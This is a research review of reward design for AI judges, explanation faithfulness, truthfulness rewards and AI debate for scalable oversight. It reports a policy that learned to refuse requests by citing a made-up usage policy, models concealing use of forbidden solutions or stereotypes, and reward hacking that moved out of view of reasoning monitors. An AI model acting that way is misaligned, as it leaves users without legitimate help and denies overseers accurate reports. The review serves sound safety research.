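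Training a judge to give better reasons doesn't always make its verdicts more accurate. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a judge read mathematical proofs, listed their flaws and gave each proof a score. Since its reward depended only on the score, it could invent a flaw in a bad proof and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues added a second checker to test whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The quality of the judge's analyses, as measured by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the judge's scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before. Even the rise in quality may be partly an artefact, because the second checker also supplied the reward.

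### What happens to the policies

Better reasons can help a policy only if they improve the judge's verdicts or scores. Wang and colleagues used their larger judges to train policies from the same starting model, then tested the policies on Arena Hard v2. In this benchmark, another model compares each policy's answers with a reference model's. On creative writing, the policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1%, and the policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On difficult general requests, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

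A convincing falsehood can raise this kind of score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate both the reasoning and the scores of a stronger model. A small model trained with these judges learned to refuse requests, cite a usage policy it had made up, and declare the refusal appropriate. On the creative-writing part of the same benchmark, it beat the reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above much more capable models. Wang and colleagues' model may not have done this, but its benchmark score can't show that it was more truthful.

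*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested policies on both checkable questions and preferences. It began with two existing judges whose verdicts were about equally accurate. On HelpSteer3, one judge's reasons failed to match the reference reasons in 40% of its correct verdicts, and the other's in 59%. A policy trained with the first judge kept improving, while one trained with the second eventually got much worse. The judges also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that their reasons caused the difference.

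Lai and colleagues then trained judges with a simpler combined reward that gave one point if the verdict was right and the reasons agreed with a reference explanation, and zero otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, mostly from the known verdicts. They used each judge to train a separate copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The middle column shows each copy's average score across two mathematics contests, a science test and a programming test.

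| Judge that trained the policy | Checkable questions | Arena Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 64.2 | 26.5 |
| 8B, untrained | 62.8 | 46.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 59.5 | 53.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| 14B, untrained | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 61.9 | 55.9 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 63.4 | 60.2 |

Every policy scored much higher on Arena Hard, which is judged by a model, but became slightly less accurate. Accuracy fell less when the judge was trained on reasons than when it was trained on verdicts alone. But on checkable questions, the untrained 8B judge did about as well as the 8B judge trained on reasons. The training requests came from ordinary users' conversations, so they may have offered little practice in mathematics or science. The results suggest that training a policy with a judge that gives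 better reasons reduces accuracy less, but they provide no evidence that it makes the policy more accurate than it was before training.

### When the experts' reasons are not the right test

Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to predict which answer human experts will favour, not which answer is true, though the two are often the same. In one comparison, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One answer suggests that Geoffrey Howe, one of Thatcher's ministers, may have described himself as "mesmerized" by her, and the other says no sources support the story. The experts preferred the second answer because they found no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark. DeepSeek-R1 chose the first answer and praised its explanation, while GPT-5 chose the second and matched all three of the experts' points.

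GPT-5 also objected that the first answer overlooked Douglas Hurd, the minister whose surname the user gave. One of the experts had noticed the wrong first name too, but the splitting step discarded that comment as extraneous, so GPT-5 got no credit for a correct and relevant observation.

The advertisement example has a similar weakness. The user wrote only "count limit 100", and the experts took this to mean characters. Answer A's four advertisements total about 65 words, so A was within the limit if the user meant words. A judge that gave that reason would have lost credit for disagreeing with the experts.

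Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to reference explanations for this reason: a rationale can be valid without resembling the reference, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims. They score a judge's reasons on three other qualities:

- soundness, or whether the evidence supports each claim
- coverage, or whether the reasons deal with the important differences between the answers
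- decision support, or whether the reasons justify the verdict

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one very low score pulls it well below their ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.43 rather than 0.63.

For each comparison of two answers, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. When all eight reached the right verdict but their reasons differed enough in quality, the researchers trained a judge to prefer the judgment with the best reasons to the one with the worst. Adding these pairs of judgments to verdict-only training raised a Llama judge's accuracy on JudgeBench from 39.1% to 42.6%. These figures are low because a judge had to choose correctly with the answers shown in both orders.

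Sun and colleagues also edited 1,000 pairs of answers to change an important fact. The original Llama judge updated its reasons in 64.5% of cases, and the judge trained with their full method did so in 88.9%. This is good evidence that the reasons depend on what the answers contain. But language models did all the checking, and they may make the same factual errors as the judge.

A judge may give correct reasons that are not the ones behind its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries and changed only the labels, for example by swapping those that said what kind of system wrote each summary. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted with the labels. They shifted less when the judges had to write down their evidence first and then score the summaries from those notes, which they could not edit. Rewarding a judge for matching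 experts' reasons does not require it to work this way, so it could in principle learn to write the expected reasons while relying on something else.

### Do models check plausible premises?

A judge also has to notice when an answer depends on an unsupported claim. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested whether models question an invented premise as readily as they notice missing information. He made two versions of each school-level word problem, adding to the question a premise that the original problem didn't support. One version's premise could be used in the calculation ("Given that Jones sells each of them for $3"), while the other's was useless for it ("Given that Jones was born in Ohio").

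With the useless premise, a model replied that it could not calculate the total because the problem contained no financial information. With the usable premise, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment. The table gives the results for 150 problems in which the premise concerned someone already in the problem. A model could both object and answer, so the percentages need not add up to 100.

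| Model | Objected, useless premise | Objected, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

The pattern was the same when the premise concerned someone new. Across both sets, a usable premise lowered the rate of objections by 8 to 30 points.

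These premises were unsupported, but Madiraju did not show that they were false. He also did not tell the models to reject information that appeared only in the question. Accepting a price the user supplies is often sensible, so the experiment shows what models do by default, not that they failed a check they were asked to make.

In another test, he either deleted one intermediate value from a worked solution or replaced it with one that was definitely wrong, then had Gemma-4-E2B continue. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion and 34.5% of the time after a replacement. It pointed out the wrong number only 34% of the time. At least for this small model, a plausible wrong number did much more harm than a missing one.

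Madiraju expected the same pattern when models acted as judges, but his prediction failed. He gave them worked solutions with either a necessary step missing or an invented supporting fact, and asked whether the answer followed. The three smaller judges rejected the two kinds of solution at almost equal rates, never above 22%. The largest, Gemma-4-26B, rejected 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of intact ones. Accepting a solution with a missing step can be reasonable if a reader could fill it in, but even this judge accepted about 70% of the solutions with an invented fact.

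Experts' reasons could give a judge practice at catching such claims, as in the Thatcher example, but only where the experts caught them first. Telling a model to check may not be enough. When Madiraju instructed Gemma-4-E2B to decide, before responding, whether to answer, ask for more information or reject the question, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and its success rate at rejecting self-contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. He tried only one such instruction on one small model, so a better instruction or a more capable model might do better.

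## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own explanations?

Rewarding a model for its explanations can make them sound better without making them more honest. In recent experiments, false answers fell most when the reward did not depend on the explanation. Ordinary preference training, and training on a model's written reasoning, often changed only what the explanations disclosed. Explanations became more honest when researchers gave the judge evidence about what had influenced the answer, or first trained the model to disclose such influences. Rewarding true statements briefly improved accuracy, but doing so for longer made the text vague.

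### What the judge cannot see

Tapwal and colleagues found that a judge's written reasons may not be what led to its verdict. A policy's explanation of its own answer can be unfaithful in the same way, and here the reward also depends partly on that explanation.

Suppose a prompt contains the solution to a problem and an instruction not to use it. A model can copy the answer and then write a derivation that leads to it. If the derivation is sound, a judge can't detect the copying from the text alone, and would need to know what the model would have answered without the solution.

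This can mislead readers, who use an explanation to decide how far to trust an answer. If the copied answer is wrong, the model may write an argument for it as smooth as a correct derivation, and a judge who sees careful working has little reason to suspect that the model started with the answer.

### Using forbidden information without saying so

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) describes two tests built around this problem. In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra question. Its prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with two solutions, including the solution to the question. The model is told not to use the solutions.

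In BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. In one sentence, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "his" or "her" service. The instructions say not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

To find out whether the model used the forbidden information, the researchers removed it and asked again. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

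- The model gave the correct or stereotypical answer when it had the forbidden information.
- It gave a different answer without that information.
- Its explanation did not mention using it.

Some answers probably change for incidental reasons whenever the prompt changes, so the count is more useful for comparing models than for estimating the absolute rate of concealment.

The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, already used the forbidden information before any further training. Having the solutions raised its accuracy in Math Book by 18.1 points, but the share of explanations that mentioned them rose by only 1.6 points.

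The researchers then used two publicly available reward models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In Math Book, the larger one scored correct answers above wrong ones, but gave lower scores to correct answers that mentioned using the book. This penalty is reasonable in itself, since the instructions forbade using the book. But the reward model could penalise only violations that appeared in the text, so the highest-scoring behaviour was to use the solution without mentioning it.

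Using this reward model only to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy in Math Book from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered admissions from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the accuracy gain was legitimate, though. The advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the reward model was also picking better answers when there was no solution to copy.

The evidence of harm is clearer on BiasQA, where stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% and the effect of naming a profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

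### Giving the judge evidence about the process

Ferreira and colleagues tried to remove the advantage a model gained by not mentioning a violation. If the model's answer changed when they took away the forbidden information, they added an admission to its text before the reward model scored it. In Math Book, the admission was "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." They added it even if the explanation already admitted this, so omitting the violation no longer raised the score.

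The experiment used two rules for adding the confession. The broad rule added it whenever the model's answers with and without the forbidden information differed. The narrow rule added it only when they differed and the answer given with the information was the correct or stereotypical one. The narrow rule is more precise, but applying it requires knowing which answer the forbidden information favors.

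A reward model ranked ten answers to each question, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the highest-ranked answer to the lowest-ranked. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations after training. "Single" means the model's most likely answer, and "majority" means the most common of 16 sampled answers.

| Reward model used in training | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
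|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 8B, ordinary | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B, broad rule | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 8B, narrow rule | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 27B, ordinary | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B, broad rule | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| 27B, narrow rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary preference training increased unfaithful explanations in six of the eight comparisons and reduced them in the other two, both on BiasQA with the smaller reward model. The effect evidently depends on what the particular reward model penalizes.

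Adding the confession gave better results than the ordinary reward in 14 of 16 comparisons. On BiasQA, it made unfaithful explanations less common than they were before training in every case, partly because the policy relied less on the profession. Compared with ordinary training, the broad rule reduced that reliance by 7.8 points and the narrow rule by 6.9. Admissions usually increased as well.

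The benefit in Math Book was small, and both failures occurred there, under the broad rule. This is probably because the reward model scored correct answers so highly that a copied answer with a confession still ranked above an honest mistake. Training on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers would then continue to favour copying.

The method also requires knowing what to remove. In these tests, the researchers knew because they had added the forbidden information to the prompts themselves. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of everything in a prompt that might sway the answer, and some influences, such as the tone of a question, are hard to remove without changing the question. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using language models to find and rewrite the relevant passages, but have not tested this.

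### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking. Ferreira and colleagues cite two earlier projects that also used this reasoning in training, penalising models when a monitor found reasoning that described a hack. Both projects ended up with models whose reasoning misled the monitor.

Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. The figures come from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures do not measure Argon.

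During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 unmentioned. If the total grew by 26%, it took 126 at the end and left about 46 unmentioned. On this rough estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

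In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, the suspicious words stayed about equally common throughout. This is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence about the hacking, which can increase in any run where the reward has a loophole.

The effect may be larger or smaller in other models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their written reasoning, and a model with less control might be less able to remove only the incriminating parts.

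### Training a model to admit its shortcuts

Developers can train a model to make admissions instead of punishing it for them. Siegel and Turpin describe one such method from the company Scale AI, called verbalization fine-tuning.

The experiments used prompts with a cue that indicated which answer would earn the reward, even if that answer was wrong. For example, the prompt might say that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. A model trained on this reward learns to choose A and argue for it without mentioning the professor. When A is wrong, the model gives a false answer with a made-up justification, which is close to the worst case for a judge who relies on explanations.

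Verbalization fine-tuning, which comes before the reward training, teaches a model to say when a cue is influencing its reasoning. The researchers then trained models with and without this fine-tuning on the faulty reward.

All the models learned to exploit the cues. The ordinary ones rarely disclosed this, while those with the extra training almost always did. The tests included cues that the extra training had not covered, so these models had not just memorised what to say about particular cues.

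This method makes the explanation more honest but the answer no more accurate, since the model still chooses A. However, the explanation "I chose A because the professor did" is much less likely to convince a careful judge than an invented proof, though this doesn't help a user who skips the explanation.

Whether the habit lasts depends on the later training. In Scale's experiments, the reward favoured the cued answer. The larger reward model in Math Book would also have favoured the cued answer, but it would have lowered the score of any explanation that disclosed the use of the cue. Ferreira and colleagues warn that later training without checks on faithfulness could undo this kind of improvement, and the Google run is an example of the pressure that could do so.

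### Rewarding the answer and leaving the explanation alone

Another approach rewards only the answer but scores "I don't know" differently from a false answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and minus one for a false answer. They compared this three-way reward with a two-way reward that gave minus one for anything except a correct answer.

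The two-way reward always favours guessing, for the reason Kalai and colleagues gave. The three-way reward matches their scheme with a confidence threshold of 0.5, so guessing raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question, so this threshold adjusts to the model's ability. If a group of eight contains one correct answer, three admissions of ignorance and four false answers, the average reward is −0.375, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more common. Once correct answers outnumber false ones on that question, admitting ignorance falls below average and becomes less common.

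Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used a language model to classify the answers during training. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on new CRAG questions, as percentages of all answers. In the first three rows, the model also received documents retrieved for each question.

| Condition | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
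| With documents, two-way reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| With documents, three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| No documents, before training | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| No documents, two-way reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| No documents, three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

Without documents, the two-way reward increased false answers by 12.7 points, and this did not require anyone to fool a judge. The model also gave slightly more correct answers.

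The three-way reward cut false answers by more than half in both conditions. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with this reward admitted ignorance 84.5% of the time and gave false answers the other 15.5%. After two-way training, nearly all answers to these questions were false.

The three-way reward reduced correct answers as well as false ones. Averaged over CRAG and three other sets of questions, when the model was given documents, correct answers fell from 52.2% under the two-way reward to 44.4% under the three-way reward, while false answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. That is almost four fewer false answers for each correct one lost, which is worthwhile in medicine but might not be where false answers do little harm.

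This measures truthfulness more directly than accuracy in mathematics does, because it separates false statements from admissions of ignorance. Wei and colleagues did not measure how convincing the remaining false answers were.

### Adding a reward for good reasoning

Wei and colleagues also tested whether rewarding the quality of the model's reasoning would help. If *r* is the reward for the answer and *q* is a score for the reasoning, they tried three ways of combining them:

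- multiplicative: *r* × (1 + *q*)
- additive: *r* + λ*q*, where λ sets the weight of the reasoning
- conditional: *q* if the answer is correct, and *r* otherwise

The choice between multiplicative and additive rewards matters most when the answer is false but the argument for it is good. Suppose *q* is 0.8 and λ is 0.5. The multiplicative reward is then −1.8 and the additive reward is −0.6, because a better argument increases the multiplicative penalty but reduces the additive one. A developer worried about convincing falsehoods should therefore be wary of the additive version.

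The table gives the results on CRAG, with documents. The reasoning score is out of 100.

| Reward | Correct answers (%) | False answers (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 50.2 |
| Answer only | 56.6 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| Multiplicative | 56.4 | 19.4 | 54.7 |
| Additive | 55.2 | 19.1 | 59.1 |
| Conditional | 54.9 | 19.3 | 55.1 |

None of the combinations had much effect on false answers. The additive reward raised the reasoning score by 2.5 points but slightly reduced correct answers. The other two lowered the reasoning score even though they rewarded it, which suggests that some of these small differences are noise or that the combinations were poorly tuned.

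The reasoning score also depends more on the answer than it appears to. Before training, reasoning scored 92 on average when the answer was correct, 12.1 when it was false and zero when the model said "I don't know". If those averages had stayed the same, the change in answers under the answer-only reward would have raised the overall reasoning score from 50.2 to about 54.4. So roughly two-thirds of the apparent improvement in reasoning could come from the model giving more correct answers.

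In the judge-training experiments, by contrast, rewarding reasons improved accuracy, probably because a judge choosing between two answers is often right by luck. A model answering a factual question is rarely right by luck, and the score of 92 suggests that the extra reward had few badly reasoned correct answers to remove.

### When the checker is too crude

The three-way reward depends on recognising correct answers. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based checker instead of a language model to check the answers, the trained model almost entirely stopped answering. On CRAG, about 96% of its responses were admissions of ignorance. Only 3.6% were false, but almost none were correct.

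A likely cause is that a simple rule-based checker rejects correct answers with unexpected wording. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, but the checker accepts only 60% of its correct answers. It accepts 48% of all answers and rejects 52%, so the average reward for answering is −0.04. "I don't know" always earns zero, so training favours it even though the model would get most questions right.

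This model would seem the most truthful in the project to someone who looked only at the rate of false answers. The two-way reward would not have caused the same collapse, because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a false answer. A reward that makes it worthwhile to admit ignorance therefore needs a more reliable checker than a reward that always encourages guessing.

### Rewarding true statements

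A judge can also check the individual statements in an explanation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, where the explanations are one model's descriptions of the internal activity of another model, Qwen3-8B, as it reads a text. A third model then tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward for the description.

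This should reward faithfulness, because a description that omits important information makes the activity harder to reconstruct, but the descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing therefore added a reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored each description from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims about the text and what was likely to come next.

They first tried penalising false claims throughout training. False claims became less common, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. For a source text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the description produced without the penalty wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. With the penalty, the description referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

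If a true claim earns as many points as a false one loses, naming a university with a 40% chance of being right loses points on average. Saying only "a university" is almost certain to be right. Like "I don't know", a vague statement can be an honest response to uncertainty, but it can also hide information the model has. A judge that checks only for false claims cannot distinguish these cases.

Bazzani and Mossing had better results when they applied the accuracy reward only for the last 50 rounds, after 500 rounds of ordinary training. They also instructed the judge to give almost no credit for statements that were true but uninformative. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, while Opus's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

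However, the judge checked claims about the text and ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not verify them. After the extra training, the descriptions were less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had inserted into Qwen's activity. The reward may have directly caused this. Mentioning a concept that is present in the model's activity but not in the text is faithful, but a judge that sees only the text will treat the concept as invented.

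In another test, closer to Math Book, they gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and checked whether the descriptions showed when the hint had caused a wrong answer. Their full set of improvements, including the accuracy reward, did not make the descriptions better at this. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the model's internal activity may contain little information about what it would have answered without the hint. If so, asking the question again without the hint, as Ferreira and colleagues did, may provide better evidence than any description.

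## When do opposing arguments help a judge tell true from false?

When a model explains its own answer, the judge hears only one side. Debate adds a second model that argues against the first, and the judge decides between them. In two recent studies, debate made people more accurate, including people who began with mistaken beliefs. With AI judges, opposing arguments helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, but sometimes lowered accuracy when the judge was already doing well without them. Almost all of these experiments measured judges' accuracy but did not use their verdicts to train a model.

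### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose answers people can't check unaided. In this zero-sum game, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information as the winner.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model that lies will lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and honesty is the best strategy for both. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

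"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks two models where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller never has to compare everything about the two places. If both models play well, each reply is the best one available, and the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the traveller's mind.

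Debate could also settle questions that are much too large for the judge. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a model claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It has to give separate counts for 0–49 and 50–99, where the true counts are 15 and 10. To reach 26, it must get at least one of them wrong. If it claims 15 and 11, its opponent challenges the 11, and the model has to split that range in two. They continue in the same way until, after about seven rounds, the model is left claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether 91 is prime. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

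Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast program, *H*, that outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If one model gives *H* an argument *x* about a question *q*, *H* can settle any question whose answer is easy to check once someone has supplied the evidence. With an opponent who can make a reply *y*, the first model wins if

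there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

To be sure of winning, a debater needs an argument that survives every possible reply. More rounds add more layers of "there is" and "for every" to this condition. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect players can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real models don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

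Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents argued for different digits by revealing pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, and Irving and colleagues think debate needs some evidence of this kind. For example, two models can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge can never see the coin.

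### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

The debate about primes works only if the opponent knows which half of the count is wrong, and finding out could take an enormous calculation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory let the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, such as 50² = 2,500, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. These protocols also work for AI systems that behave partly at random.

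Experiments with human debaters, which Irving described in a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, revealed another problem. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but one dishonest strategy kept working. A debater would give a long, complicated argument for a false answer, in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it.

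In an obfuscated argument, an error is hard to find among many steps. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. If the honest debater can't find it either, this lie is easier to tell than to refute, which contradicts the central claim of debate.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover–estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each smaller claim a probability of being true, so it can signal doubt without locating the flaw. The prover can then dispute one of the estimates, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim.

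In the 100-step argument, the estimator could give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is has no good way to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

However, an honest prover with 100 true steps could face the same estimates. Raising each one from 99% to 99.9% would increase the chance that the whole argument is right from 37% to about 90%, but a difference of 0.9 points is hard to argue about. The method therefore requires stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. An argument with several independent lines of support is more likely to meet this requirement than a long chain in which every step is essential.

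Irving requires stability, and also requires that the prover know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Without the second condition, he notes, someone could rewrite a problem mathematically so that it always seemed to have plenty of independent evidence. It is unclear how many important questions meet both conditions. In the 2026 interview, Irving still said there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that they could affect any method that relies on a model to explain why something is true.

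Recent experiments provide little evidence of how serious the problem is. Irving thinks most of them have been too small or too easy for it to show up. He also told 80,000 Hours that current models can manage only a couple of rounds of argument before their accuracy declines, whereas people can debate for hours.

Researchers also disagree about whether problems like this can be solved in time. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 discussion between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement, but he does not think existing methods are good enough. He said in the interview that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that any method now in use would keep working as models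 become much more capable.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Debate should favour the truth if lying puts a debater at a disadvantage. But a model may believe the false answer it argues for, and could then argue as well as an honest opponent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe.

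In one study, researchers asked four models about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They also reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145 of the original 300. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

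The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they believed. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But models often learn from similar data, so the judge may have shared many of the debaters' beliefs. If it did, it might have preferred those positions regardless of how well the models argued for them.

A separate comparison gave the opposite result. GPT-5 compared two arguments that the same model had written about the same question, one for the position that model believed and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's belief higher, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge that rewards the better-written argument may therefore reward the position the model does not believe.

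Before some of the debates, the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's belief and let the model pick a side. The models generally chose the judge's side over their own. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the one who spoke second, who could answer the other's latest argument. Many experiments avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time.

None of these questions had an agreed correct answer, so the study measured persuasiveness and not whether the judge found the truth.

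### When the debaters know more than the judge

Researchers usually test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer with no opponent. The judge can often ask the model questions. In the standard version, the researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong about half the time.

Early results, reviewed by Elasky and colleagues, depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and others let debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and others found that debate also helped weaker AI judges when the passage was hidden, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges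 more accurate. That same year, Kenton and others gave weak AI judges the same information as the debaters in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and found that debate helped little or not at all.

A judge who can't read the passage can learn a lot from the quotations each side picks. This makes debate useful for finding evidence, but it does not show that debate helps a judge evaluate evidence the judge already has.

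Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied 68 people who already had strong opinions about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The participants judged whether 121 factual claims were true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. Participants gave a first answer, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The models could cite relevant sources, and participants could question the models. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

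| Participants' prior views | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare each group's accuracy after debate with its accuracy after consultancy. They differ because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

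Consultancy had a small average effect on accuracy because two large, opposite effects largely cancelled out. The paper's detailed results imply that participants' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer, and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Participants mostly followed the consultant, whichever side it took. The results for wrong answers directly measure how often a judge accepts a convincing falsehood.

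Participants were also less likely to abandon a correct answer after debate than after consultancy. Among those with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Their confidence was also more realistic after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so participants did only slightly better than that after debate and did worse after consultancy.

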